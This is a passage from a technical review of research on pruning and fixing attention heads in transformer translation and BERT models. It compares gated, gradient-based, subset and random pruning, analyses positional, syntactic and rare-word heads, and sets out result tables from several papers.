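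Their task was SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage doesn't answer. They measured F1, which here reflects how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. On BERT-base, they compared pruning heads at random, by Michel and colleagues' gradient score, and with learned gates. Random pruning did worst and the gates did best, removing 48% of heads with a loss of less than 5 F1 points.

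BERT-large did better, as removing 44.3% of its attention lowered its F1 only from 84.6 to 84.2, the median of five runs. This is good evidence that learned gates can find many dispensable heads even when the rest of the network can't adjust.

McCarley and colleagues also put gates on the units inside BERT's feed-forward networks. They pruned both the heads and these units at increasing values of $\lambda$, with and without one more pass of ordinary training afterwards.

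| Attention removed | Feed-forward units removed | F1 without further training | F1 with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.0% | 48.1% | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| 53.1% | 64.9% | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| 57.6% | 73.7% | 76.8 | 82.4 |
| 60.1% | 78.4% | 67.8 | 81.5 |

Further training recovered 1.1 points at the lightest level of pruning and 13.7 at the heaviest, which means much of the damage from heavy pruning was reversible. The table can't show how much of this applies to attention, because the feed-forward networks lost even more.

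### The two methods on the same models

In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) compared Michel and colleagues' method with Voita and colleagues'. They tested both methods on BERT-base, using MNLI, and on a small German-to-English translation model with 72 heads.

They also introduced their own method because the penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the number of heads only indirectly. On BERT, raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11. Sometimes a higher weight left more heads than a lower one, and no weight, however low, left more than 117 of the 144. To compare the methods with the same number of heads, they had to restore the pruned heads with the highest gate values or remove the remaining heads with the lowest.

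Differentiable subset pruning lets the researcher fix the number of heads, $K$, in advance. Each head has a learned weight $w_h$, to which the method adds random noise $n_h$. It then selects the $K$ heads with the highest totals. A hard selection has no useful gradient, so during training the method replaces it with a softer one, starting with

$$g_h^{(1)} = \frac{\exp(r_h/\tau)}{\sum_{h'} \exp(r_{h'}/\tau)}, \qquad r_h = w_h + n_h.$$

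With totals of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the three heads get 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the first gets more than 0.999. The method repeats this step $K$ times, each time lowering the totals of heads it has already selected, and adds up the results to get the gates. The temperature falls during training, which pushes each gate toward 0 or 1. When Li and colleagues kept 12 heads in BERT, the selection stopped changing after 14,000 training steps, and the rest of training improved the network with those heads fixed.

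They tested this method in two versions, one with the model's weights fixed after ordinary training and one in which the weights and the selection train together. Comparing the two separates the effect of choosing heads better from the effect of letting the model adapt.

| BERT heads kept (of 144) | Gradient score, weights fixed | Subset pruning, weights fixed | Voita-style gates, weights trained | Subset pruning, weights trained |
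|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 84.24 | 83.27 | 84.42 | 84.41 |
| 72 | 82.47 | 82.95 | 83.93 | 83.48 |
| 48 | 79.26 | 79.10 | 83.24 | 83.22 |
| 24 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.02 | 81.54 |
| 12 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 76.91 | 79.74 |
| 4 | 33.49 | 42.64 | 73.12 | 75.06 |

*Accuracy on the "mismatched" MNLI validation set, in per cent.*

At 96 heads, the gradient score did about as well as the gates. At 48 heads, learning the selection made no difference as long as the weights stayed fixed, but training the weights added about four points of accuracy. At 24 heads, learning the selection raised accuracy by 23 points, and training the weights added another 11.

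Extra training doesn't explain the gates' advantage here. The methods that trained the weights ran for the same number of passes as ordinary fine-tuning, and those with fixed weights needed one more pass to score or select the heads. The Voita-style gates were therefore active throughout fine-tuning, whereas Voita and colleagues added theirs to a finished model.

The differences on the translation model were much larger.

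| Translation heads kept (of 72) | Gradient score, weights fixed | Subset pruning, weights fixed | Voita-style gates, weights trained | Subset pruning, weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 32.87 | 34.19 | 34.10 | 34.52 |
| 60 | 11.18 | 32.21 | 34.14 | 34.83 |
| 48 | 2.64 | 31.58 | 34.20 | 34.82 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 20.40 | 33.44 | 33.72 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 3.80 | 32.33 | 32.74 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 29.09 | 30.33 |

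*BLEU on the IWSLT 2014 test set. The full model scores about 34.5.*

The gradient score's results look too poor to be typical. Pruning only 12 heads (17%) reduced BLEU to 11.18, whereas Michel and colleagues pruned larger shares of the heads in both of their translation models with much less damage.

One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' formula for the score leaves out the normalisation within each layer. If their code left it out too, the pruning may have removed every head from some essential layers early on. The table probably makes Michel and colleagues' method look weaker for translation than it is, but the advantage of training the weights doesn't depend on that column. With 24 heads, subset pruning scored 20.40 BLEU with fixed weights and 33.72 with trained ones.

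Subset pruning and the Voita-style gates performed about equally well until few heads remained. On BERT, subset pruning then scored higher at every head count from 12 down to 2. The size of its lead is uncertain because individual results with so few heads vary a good deal. For example, a third method, which trained the weights, scored 73.79% with 12 heads and 78.91% with 11.

In the translation model, subset pruning kept far more cross-attention heads than heads of the other two types. Once fewer than 16 heads remained, it had removed every encoder head. The 12-head model's encoder therefore moved no information between source words, yet the model lost only about 1.8 BLEU. Its decoder could adapt, whereas Voita and colleagues froze theirs.

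## Which heads survived, and what do they attend to?

Voita and colleagues labelled the encoder heads in four full-sized translation models before pruning them, to see which kinds survived. Three of the models translated from English, one each into Russian, German and French, and each was trained on 2.5 million WMT sentence pairs. The fourth was the English-to-Russian subtitle model. Heads that attended to neighbouring words or to grammatically related words were the hardest to remove.

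### Confidence

The simplest measure is a head's confidence, which is its largest attention weight, averaged over all the tokens in a set of sentences:

$$\mathrm{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{i}\, \alpha_{t,i}.$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a head's largest weights for three tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its confidence is 0.7. A head that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has a confidence of 0.1.

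Voita and colleagues exclude the end-of-sentence marker from the maximum because they don't regard it as a real token. A head that gives the marker a weight of 0.97 and each of three words 0.01 therefore has a confidence of 0.01. This makes sense if confidence is meant to indicate importance, since heads that attend mostly to a marker often output almost nothing.

But confidence, like an attention map, reflects only the weights, so a confident head may still contribute little to the translation.

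### Layer-wise relevance propagation

For a more direct measure of importance, Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers originally developed to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. LRP starts with the model's output and works backwards, dividing the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn. The total must stay the same at every layer. This is the conservation principle:

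$$f = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)},$$

where $f$ is the output score and $R_d^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$.

Suppose that a neuron $v$ adds up two inputs. The first has a value of 3 and a connection weight of 2, so it contributes 6. The second has a value of 2 and a connection weight of 1, so it contributes 2. If $v$ has a relevance of 4, the first input gets 6/8 of it, or 3, and the second gets 2/8, or 1. The two shares still add up to 4. In general, input $u$ gets the share

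$$w_{u\to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'},$$

and a neuron that feeds several others collects a share from each of them. Where the network multiplies two numbers instead of adding them, each gets a share in proportion to its own size. An attention weight of 0.5 multiplied by a value of 1.5 would get a quarter of the relevance, and the value would get the rest.

These rules are conventions, and they can give odd results. If the second input contributed −2 instead of 2, the shares would be 6/4 and −2/4, and the inputs would receive relevance of 6 and −2. The total would still be 4, but the first input would receive more than the total. Voita and colleagues also ignore the network's non-linear activation functions when they pass relevance back. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a later paper that Voita co-wrote,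 notes that the original form of LRP doesn't apply directly to attention layers. Anyone who uses it on a transformer has to choose extra rules, and the ranking of heads may depend on that choice.

Voita and colleagues score a head by how much it contributes to the logit of the model's most likely next token. They propagate that logit back through the network to give each neuron in the head's output a relevance value, add up these values, and divide by the total for all heads in the layer. They then average the result over every token the model generates for the development set. These scores rank heads within a layer but can't be compared between layers.

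A head can also have high relevance without being necessary. In the earlier example of two duplicate heads, LRP would give each head half of the relevance, whereas both had a gradient score of zero. LRP measures how much a head contributes to the intact model's output, not how the output would change if the head were removed.

In every layer, LRP ranked a few heads far above the rest. These were mostly the same heads that had high confidence. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

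Voita and colleagues then examined some of the attention maps, concentrating on heads with high relevance, and noticed three patterns: attention to an adjacent token, to a grammatically related token, and to rare tokens. They were less likely to notice any patterns in the less relevant heads, so the match between relevance and recognisable roles partly reflects where they looked.

### Positional heads

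A head counts as positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was always the previous or next token.

This criterion alone would include a head whose largest weight was only slightly above the others, but the average maximum weight was above 0.8 for every positional head in all the language pairs. Each of these heads therefore outputs little more than the value vector of one neighbour. The positional heads were also largely the ones with the highest confidence and relevance.

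This role has the strongest evidence of the three because its definition is strict and needs no outside tool to label the sentences. A head with no positional preference would almost never meet the 90% threshold across a large set of sentences.

### Syntactic heads

A dependency relation is a grammatical link between two words in a sentence. In "The committee rejected the new plan", "committee" is the subject of "rejected", "plan" is its direct object, and the adjective "new" modifies "plan". Voita and colleagues tested four relations: subject, direct object, adjectival modifier and adverbial modifier. They chose these partly because some of them affect word endings in Russian, German or French.

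They parsed many held-out sentences with CoreNLP, a program that automatically identifies dependency relations. They used the same 50,000 English sentences for all the WMT models. They then counted how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the word linked by a given relation. In the verb-to-object direction, a head is correct on the example if its largest weight from "rejected" falls on "plan".

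Related words are often a typical distance apart, so a head could score well without tracking grammar. The baseline for each relation therefore always guesses that relation's most common relative position. A head counts as syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% above this baseline.

| Relation | Direction of attention | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
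|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Verb to subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject | Subject to verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Object | Verb to object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object | Object to verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Adjective | Noun to adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective | Adjective to noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adverb | Verb to adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb | Adverb to verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

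*Accuracy in per cent for the two English-to-Russian models.*

A high accuracy in the table is not always strong evidence that a head tracks syntax. On WMT, the best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, but a head that always attended to the word before the noun would be right 72% of the time, because English adjectives usually stand there. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of only 41%. The distance between a verb and its object varies because articles and adjectives come between them, and this head evidently adjusts to that.

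The number of relations that pass the test depends on what "10% higher" means. If it means ten percentage points, five of the eight rows pass on WMT and four on subtitles, and two of the five WMT rows are exactly ten points above the baseline. If it means a tenth more than the baseline, six rows pass on each dataset, including three of the four adverb results. *Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation*, a review, concludes that only the subject and object heads did substantially better than the baseline. That is a fair summary, although the head that linked adjectives to nouns on WMT is a borderline case.

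On WMT, even the best head for finding a verb's subject was wrong more than half the time. Some of these errors may come from the CoreNLP parser, since a head that finds the true subject is counted as wrong if the parser chose a different word.

The table lists the best of 48 heads for each row, and choosing the best could overstate its accuracy, as it could in Michel and colleagues' one-head results. This matters little here because, with 50,000 sentences, chance errors in a head's accuracy are very small compared with gains of 30 points.

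A head that beats the baseline may not be following grammar. The baseline guesses a fixed distance, so a head could beat it with a rule such as "attend to the next noun". That rule finds the object in both "rejected the plan" and "rejected the new plan", where the distances differ, but it fails in "rejected after a long debate the new plan", where the next noun is "debate". Voita and colleagues didn't test a next-noun baseline. Their results show that some heads do more than attend to a fixed position, but not how close these heads come to parsing a sentence.

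The accuracy measure also ignores the end marker. A head that gives the marker a weight of 0.90, the object 0.06 and every other word less than 0.06 still counts as correct. A head can therefore be labelled "syntactic" even if most of its output doesn't come from the related word. Positional heads do draw mostly on the neighbouring word, since their maximum weight averages over 0.8.

### Differences between news and subtitles

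The best head for finding a verb's subject was right 45% of the time on WMT and 77% on subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects how much the model needs to find the subject in order to make the Russian verb agree with it. About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, so a model that always assumed the third person would usually be right. In the subtitles, 32% are in the first person, 21% in the second and 47% in the third, so finding the subject matters more. Voita and colleagues leave a proper analysis of this hypothesis to later work.

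Other explanations are possible. The subtitle model had more than twice as much training data, and its sentences were about a third as long, so a head had fewer words to attend to. But short sentences can't explain every result in the table, because verb-to-object accuracy was lower on subtitles (61%) than on WMT (78%).

Voita and colleagues compared models with Russian, German and French as target languages and found syntactic heads in all three. The relations that affect word endings in the target language were among those the heads followed most accurately, but the researchers say they can't draw strong conclusions from this about the effect of the target language.

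Even before pruning, several heads in each model tracked the same syntactic relation. These heads were partly redundant, so a model could lose one and still track the relation.

### The rare-word head

The most relevant head in the first layer, the one with low confidence, most often pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. All four models had such a head, and LRP ranked it far above the others in its layer.

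To measure this, Voita and colleagues left out sentences whose tokens were all among the 500 most common, because none of those tokens is really rare. In the remaining subtitle sentences, the head's largest weight fell on the rarest token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In the WMT models, it fell on one of the two rarest more than half the time.

The pattern is clearly not due to chance, although the paper gives no baseline for these figures. As a rough baseline, a head that attended to one token at random in an eight-token sentence, the average length for the subtitles, would pick the rarest token 12.5% of the time and one of the two rarest 25% of the time. In a WMT sentence of average length, 24 tokens, it would pick one of the two rarest about 8% of the time.

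It is less certain that the head attends to rare tokens because they are rare. Rare tokens tend to be names and words with specific meanings, while the most common ones are words such as "the" and "of". A head that attends to informative words would therefore also attend to rare ones most of the time. Comparing common and rare words of the same kind, such as nouns, would help separate the two explanations.

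Because the head is in the first layer, its input vectors contain only each token's identity and position, so it must distinguish rare tokens by their own vectors. Its confidence is low, which means that even its largest attention weight is modest. Its output is therefore a blend in which the rare word counts for more than the others, whereas a positional head copies a single neighbour.

The consistency across models makes it unlikely that the head is an accident of one training run. But all four models translate from English and share an architecture, and Voita and colleagues don't explain why translation should benefit from such a head.

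### The roles at 17 heads and below

Voita and colleagues tracked these roles while pruning the encoder of the subtitle model, with the decoder frozen. They relabelled the heads in each pruned model, so the labels describe what a surviving head did after the extra training, which may differ from what it did before. They produced each pruned model separately from the same full model, using a different penalty each time. A role "pruned last" is one still present in the smallest of these models.

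With 17 of the 48 heads left, the encoder still had every role the researchers had identified in the full model. They conclude that these roles are the most important.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a role with several heads is likely to keep at least one of them by chance. If we picked 17 of the 48 heads at random, a role with one head would survive 35% of the time, a role with two heads 59% of the time, and a role with four heads 84% of the time. All the roles are less likely to survive together, so the result still favours the conclusion, but the models with fewer than 17 heads are a better test.

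In those models, Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" from one head to another. Some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well, giving them two or more roles.

A head can meet both definitions, attending to the previous word at least 90% of the time and also tracking grammar, because the 90% criterion allows one exception in ten tokens. In a ten-word sentence, for example, a head could attend to the previous word for nine of the words and, for the object, attend to the verb further back.

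The smallest model had only four encoder heads, so some heads had to perform more than one role or some roles had to be lost. If we read the 10% criterion as percentage points, the subtitle table contains four syntactic roles. Adding a rare-word role and at least one positional role brings the total to six or more.

The rare-word head is still present when 17 heads remain, but the paper's text does not say at what number it disappears. The introduction names only positional and syntactic heads as the last to be pruned, and the list of key findings also omits rare words. The abstract and conclusion refer more broadly to "specialized heads", which could include the rare-word head. The narrower wording suggests, but does not establish, that the rare-word head is pruned before the positional and syntactic heads.

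If the top head in the first layer were pruned early, that would not necessarily contradict its high LRP score. The scores are relative to the other heads in the same layer, so this head may contribute less to the translation than a middling head in another layer.

### Does a recognisable role make a head important?

The pruning results are fairly good evidence that surviving heads have recognisable roles. The gates never used the relevance scores or the labels, although the review mentioned above describes the procedure as pruning heads in order of importance. Relevance and pruning are therefore separate measures, and both favour positional and syntactic heads.

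The evidence for the three roles covers only encoder heads, and the analysis of which roles survive pruning covers only one English-to-Russian model. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three types of attention, most of the remaining heads were in decoder self-attention or cross-attention, which the three roles don't cover.

A head with a recognisable role may still be pruned. If 20 of 48 heads have a role and pruning leaves only 10 of those 20, every survivor has a role, but half of the heads with roles are gone. Something like this must have happened in the smallest models, since several heads had tracked the same syntactic relation. The drift in heads' roles also shows that a function can remain after the head that originally performed it is pruned. Likewise, BERT did no worse when either of the two heads that linked words in the same semantic frame was removed.

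Older translation systems relied on hand-designed features, such as syntax. In *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, a later account of this work, Voita argues that a neural model learns to use some of its heads to represent the same features. This comes close to the strongest claim about these roles, that they cause the good translations. The attention patterns fit Voita's description, but they don't show that the translations depend on them.

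The labels describe only a head's attention weights, but whether its gate stays open depends on its whole output. A syntactic head might be useful because of the information it takes from the related word or from the rest of the sentence.

A more direct test would remove every head with a given role, as Guan and colleagues did in BERT-large, but compare the effect with that of removing a matched set of other heads. The result would still depend on whether the model was retrained. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a blog post about the paper, predicts that removing even one head without retraining would break the model, because the other parts would have adapted to that head even if it produced only noise. Michel and colleagues' single removals contradict this for most heads, but the concern is reasonable when many heads are removed at once. With retraining, another head could take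 over the role and hide its importance.

As the encoder lost heads, some positional heads took on new syntactic patterns, which the training objective rewarded only for their effect on translation. This change is probably the best sign in these experiments that the heads' roles are useful.

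## Can fixed patterns replace the learned heads?

Many of the encoder heads that survived pruning attended almost entirely to the previous or next token. A programmer could specify such patterns in advance, so a model might translate equally well with them built in from the start. In 2020 two groups trained translation models this way. Fixed self-attention lowered BLEU only slightly, and even helped when training data was scarce, but fixed cross-attention made translation much worse.

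### Seven fixed heads and one learned head

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, changed only the encoder of Transformer-base. In each of its six layers, seven of the eight heads had fixed attention weights and one learned its weights as usual. The seven patterns were the same in every layer:

- **Current token:** all the weight on the token itself.
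- **Previous token:** all the weight on the token before.
- **Next token:** all the weight on the token after.
- **Earlier context:** weight on every token at least two positions back, most of it on the nearest.
- **Later context:** the mirror image of the earlier context.
- **End of sentence:** weight on the whole sentence, increasing towards the end.
- **Start of sentence:** the reverse, with most weight near the start.

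The last four patterns use cubes to set the weights. For the fifth token in a sentence, the earlier context covers the first three tokens, with weights in the proportions 1³, 2³ and 3³. Dividing these by their sum, 36, gives 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75. A fixed head still has trained value and output matrices, so it can learn what information to pass on from these positions.

Raganato and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary model and with one that had a single learned head per encoder layer and no fixed heads.

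| Training sentence pairs | Translation | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Korean to English | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |
| 133,000 | English to Vietnamese | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese to English | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| 159,000 | German to English | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| 2.9 million | English to German | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
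| 2.9 million | German to English | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| 11.5 million | English to German | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |
| 11.5 million | German to English | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |

*BLEU with six encoder and six decoder layers.*

With fewer than 160,000 sentence pairs, the fixed patterns raised BLEU by 1.2 to 3.0 points over the ordinary models. A small dataset may not contain enough examples for a model to learn that neighbouring words matter, and the fixed patterns build this in from the start. But heavily tuned models from earlier work scored higher than the fixed models, with 33.60 on the German-to-English data and 10.37 on the Korean, so better tuning of the ordinary models might have closed some of the gap.

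With more data, the fixed patterns lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU. The losses at 2.9 million sentence pairs were not statistically significant. The paper says that results "do not degrade" with 11.5 million pairs either, which is generous given the 0.60-point loss on German to English.

The last column shows how much of this success comes from the patterns themselves. At 2.9 million pairs, a model with one head per encoder layer scored 1.15 and 0.82 BLEU below the ordinary model. Adding the fixed heads recovered 0.76 and 0.44 of that. The patterns help, but the gap was only about one point because the encoder needed few heads.

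Raganato and colleagues also replaced the last learned head with an eighth fixed pattern, which attends only to the final token. The model then scored 24.64 and 30.56 BLEU in the two German directions, almost the same as with one learned head.

### Agreement and ambiguous words

An average BLEU score could hide errors in sentences where distant words matter. Raganato and colleagues looked for such errors with contrastive tests, in which a model scores a correct translation and a copy with one deliberate error. The model passes if it gives the correct version the higher score.

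One test covered subject-verb agreement in English-to-German translation, where the verb may be many words away from its subject. With six decoder layers, the fixed patterns made no detectable difference at any distance, and neither did disabling the learned head.

The other test covered German words with several English meanings, using the ContraWSD and MuCoW test sets. The clue to the right meaning can be anywhere in the sentence, so local patterns might miss it.

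| Decoder layers | Encoder heads | ContraWSD | MuCoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Eight learned | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| 6 | Seven fixed, one learned | 83.4% | 77.2% |
| 6 | Same model, learned head disabled | 81.6% | 75.7% |
| 1 | Eight learned | 80.4% | 74.1% |
| 1 | Seven fixed, one learned | 79.3% | 73.4% |
| 1 | Same model, learned head disabled | 76.1% | 72.1% |

The fixed model did slightly better than the ordinary one with a six-layer decoder but slightly worse with a one-layer decoder, which suggests that a deep decoder can make up for a simpler encoder.

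The paper concludes from the table rows for disabled heads that the learned head plays a key role in choosing word meanings. But Raganato and colleagues disabled that head after training, so the rest of the network had no chance to adapt. They did not run the word-meaning test on the model trained with eight fixed heads, which would have shown whether the task needs a learned encoder head.

### Attention as a bell curve

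You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed every self-attention head, in the decoder as well as the encoder. They took the weights from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. If a head's curve is centred on position $c$, the weight on position $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(j-c)^2/2}.$$

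The centre is the current token, the previous token or the next one. In the sentence "The committee rejected the plan", the weights for the current token "rejected" are as follows.

| Centre of the curve | The | committee | rejected | the | plan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.242 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.941 |
| Current token | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.991 |
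| Next token | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.941 |

The rows don't sum to 1 because part of each curve falls outside the sentence, and You and colleagues didn't rescale the remaining weights. The shortfall is largest at the edges of the sentence. For the first word, a head centred on the previous position has a total weight of only 0.30.

Half the encoder heads were centred on the previous token and half on the next. In the decoder, half were centred on the previous token and half on the current one. Weiqiu You and colleagues chose this arrangement on the smallest English-to-German dataset and used it unchanged elsewhere.

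| Training sentence pairs | Translation | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Cross-attention fixed too | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197,000 | English to German | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| 197,000 | German to English | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| 223,000 | English to Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| 223,000 | Japanese to English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
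| 612,000 | English to Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| 612,000 | Romanian to English | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| 4.5 million | English to German | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 10.5 million | English to French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

*BLEU scores. Self-attention is fixed in all of the last three columns.*

Replacing learned self-attention with fixed patterns changed BLEU by between +0.4 and −1.2. The first row's score is slightly inflated because it comes from the development data that You and colleagues used to choose the arrangement. The largest loss came with the largest dataset, as it did for Raganato and colleagues. Learned self-attention may therefore help more when there is enough data to train it well, although the two studies cover only a few large datasets.

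The neighbour patterns improve translation in these models. When You and colleagues trained an English-to-Romanian model with no self-attention, it scored 27.0 BLEU. Fixed self-attention raised this to 32.9, and learned self-attention to 33.0. Attending to both sides of a word also helps. Making all the heads in the lowest and highest encoder layers attend to the left cut the score on the small English-to-German dataset from 30.3 to 28.1.

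The bell curve itself matters less. Copying one neighbour's value vector, with no averaging, lowered BLEU by 0.5 on the small English-to-German dataset and by 1.0 on English to Romanian.

Fixing self-attention made translation only 6% faster, because the large feed-forward layers take up much of the computing time.

### Cross-attention needs to be learned

A fixed cross-attention head needs a rule for estimating which source word corresponds to the current target word. Weiqiu You and colleagues used the ratio of average sentence lengths. Their English sentences averaged 22.9 tokens and their Japanese sentences 16.0, a ratio of 1.43, so at the tenth Japanese token the attention curves were centred on the thirteenth, fourteenth and fifteenth English tokens.

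Fixing the cross-attention heads as well may work only if the two languages put their words in roughly the same order. English-to-Japanese translation lost about half its score. English-to-French lost the least, scoring 3.5 points below the model with only self-attention fixed. Word order is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two models also had very different amounts of training data.

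Models with a single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer, and none in the other layers, recovered most of the loss on the smaller datasets. They scored 1.1 to 3.3 BLEU below the fully learned models.

### Where fixed self-attention does worse

The gap between the model with fixed self-attention and the ordinary model was roughly the same at every sentence length. One reason may be that information can move a few positions in each layer, so it can cross a good part of a sentence over six layers. When cross-attention was fixed as well, the gap grew with sentence length.

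Contrastive tests on English-to-German translation found some weaknesses.

| Deliberate error | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Cross-attention fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb doesn't agree with its subject | 87.5% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| "Nicht" (not) left out | 94.0% | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| "Kein" (no) left out | 91.4% | 88.3% | 79.9% |
| "Kein" wrongly added | 94.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

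*Share of cases in which the model preferred the correct translation.*

The fixed models were worse at detecting a missing "kein" but better at detecting an added one. They may have favoured translations without the word, which would lower the first score and raise the second. If so, the 98.7% doesn't mean the model handles negation better.

The gap in subject-verb agreement grew with the distance between subject and verb. Raganato and colleagues found no such gap with a six-layer decoder, but they kept one learned head per encoder layer and did not change the decoder's self-attention.

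### Training without learned heads and taking them away

A model trained with fixed patterns may learn a different solution from a model whose learned heads are removed after training. Weiqiu You and colleagues found signs of this in the feed-forward layers. They trained English-to-Romanian models with four encoder and four decoder layers, with and without feed-forward layers. Leaving out the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 1.8 points when self-attention was learned and by 3.2 when it was fixed. The fixed model evidently relied more on its feed-forward layers, which did some of what learned attention would otherwise do. Its good score therefore doesn't show that the learned heads in an ordinary model contribute nothing.

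Raganato and colleagues found that disabling the one learned head in every encoder layer after training lowered BLEU by 0.58 for English to German and 0.78 for German to English. Training with a fixed pattern in that head's place barely lowered BLEU. Disabling the fixed previous-token heads after training lowered it by over 3 points, more than disabling any other pattern did.

The difference is larger for cross-attention. Michel et al.'s model lost 13.56 BLEU when pruning left one head in its last cross-attention layer and all the heads in the other five. You et al. trained models with one head in that layer and no cross-attention in the others, and these lost at most 3.3 BLEU. The models and languages differ, but the most likely explanation for a gap this large is that You et al.'s models adapted to the single head during training.

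Neighbour patterns do much worse when researchers put them into an already trained model. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took pre-trained models such as BERT and RoBERTa, froze their weights, and trained only a small classifier on top. They replaced the attention weights in every head with either a generic pattern, similar to You and colleagues', in which weight declines with distance, or the head's own average pattern over many texts.

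| RoBERTa-base | MNLI accuracy | Named-entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 78% | 92% |
| Each head's own average pattern | 69% | 89% |
| Generic neighbour pattern | 65% | 77% |
| All heads zeroed | 66% | 57% |

The named-entity task is to mark the names of people, places and organisations. Neighbouring words help with this, and the generic pattern did much better than zeroing. On MNLI, the generic pattern was no better than having no attention. Each head's own average did better than the generic pattern on both tasks, so even heads with a fairly stable pattern don't all share the same simple one.

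Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested the effect of adaptation by varying when they fixed the heads. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model and replaced the attention weights of a quarter of its heads with averages. Doing this a quarter of the way through training raised perplexity by 2.7% at first, but the increase shrank to 0.7% by the end of training. Doing it after training raised perplexity by 8.2%.

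The chosen heads were those whose weights varied least between texts, and they were not neighbour heads. On average they put 19% of their weight on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. The measure favours heads that spread their attention widely, so this doesn't show that neighbour heads are hard to fix, but it does mean that "fixed" and "local" are separate properties. Across three training runs, fixing the chosen heads halfway through training raised final perplexity by 0.7%, and pruning them at the same point raised it by 0.8%, so the model could do almost as well without them for the rest of training.

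Fixed patterns also have limits that may not show up in translation scores. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained language models with random attention weights that never changed. On a task of finding the value paired with a given key among up to 30 pairs, these models scored 11%, while ordinary transformers scored 100%. A model with random, frozen query and key matrices, whose attention weights still depended on the input, scored 97%.

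The translation models use neighbour patterns instead of these random ones, but neighbour patterns would also be poorly suited to finding a key that can appear anywhere. A translation model with fixed self-attention can still search the source sentence with its learned cross-attention.

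## Do randomly chosen heads serve as well as the survivors?

Gated pruning chooses which heads to keep and lets the rest of the model adapt, so its good scores could come mainly from the choice of heads or from the extra training. Pruning heads at random while keeping the extra training helps separate the two effects. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) did this with Transformer-base and BERT-base in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*. Removing a random 60% of the heads from their translation models caused almost no loss of BLEU, although Voita and colleagues' gates did better when few heads remained.

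### Removing heads by chance

The researchers trained one model to translate from English to Russian and another from English to German, each on 2.5 million WMT sentence pairs. They zeroed randomly drawn heads and trained the rest of the model for another 30 epochs. They did this with three different draws at each pruning level and averaged the scores.

| Heads removed | English to Russian | English to German |
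|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| 50% | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| 60% | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| 75% | −0.87 | −0.46 |
| 81% | −1.12 | −1.15 |
| 87% | −1.62 | −1.03 |

*Change in BLEU on newstest2014. The intact models scored 29.09 for Russian and 27.95 for German.*

The model in the last row keeps one head in each of its 18 attention layers, and with retraining it lost less than two BLEU points. Michel and colleagues' translation model lost 13.56 points when only its last cross-attention layer was cut to one head, but they didn't retrain it.

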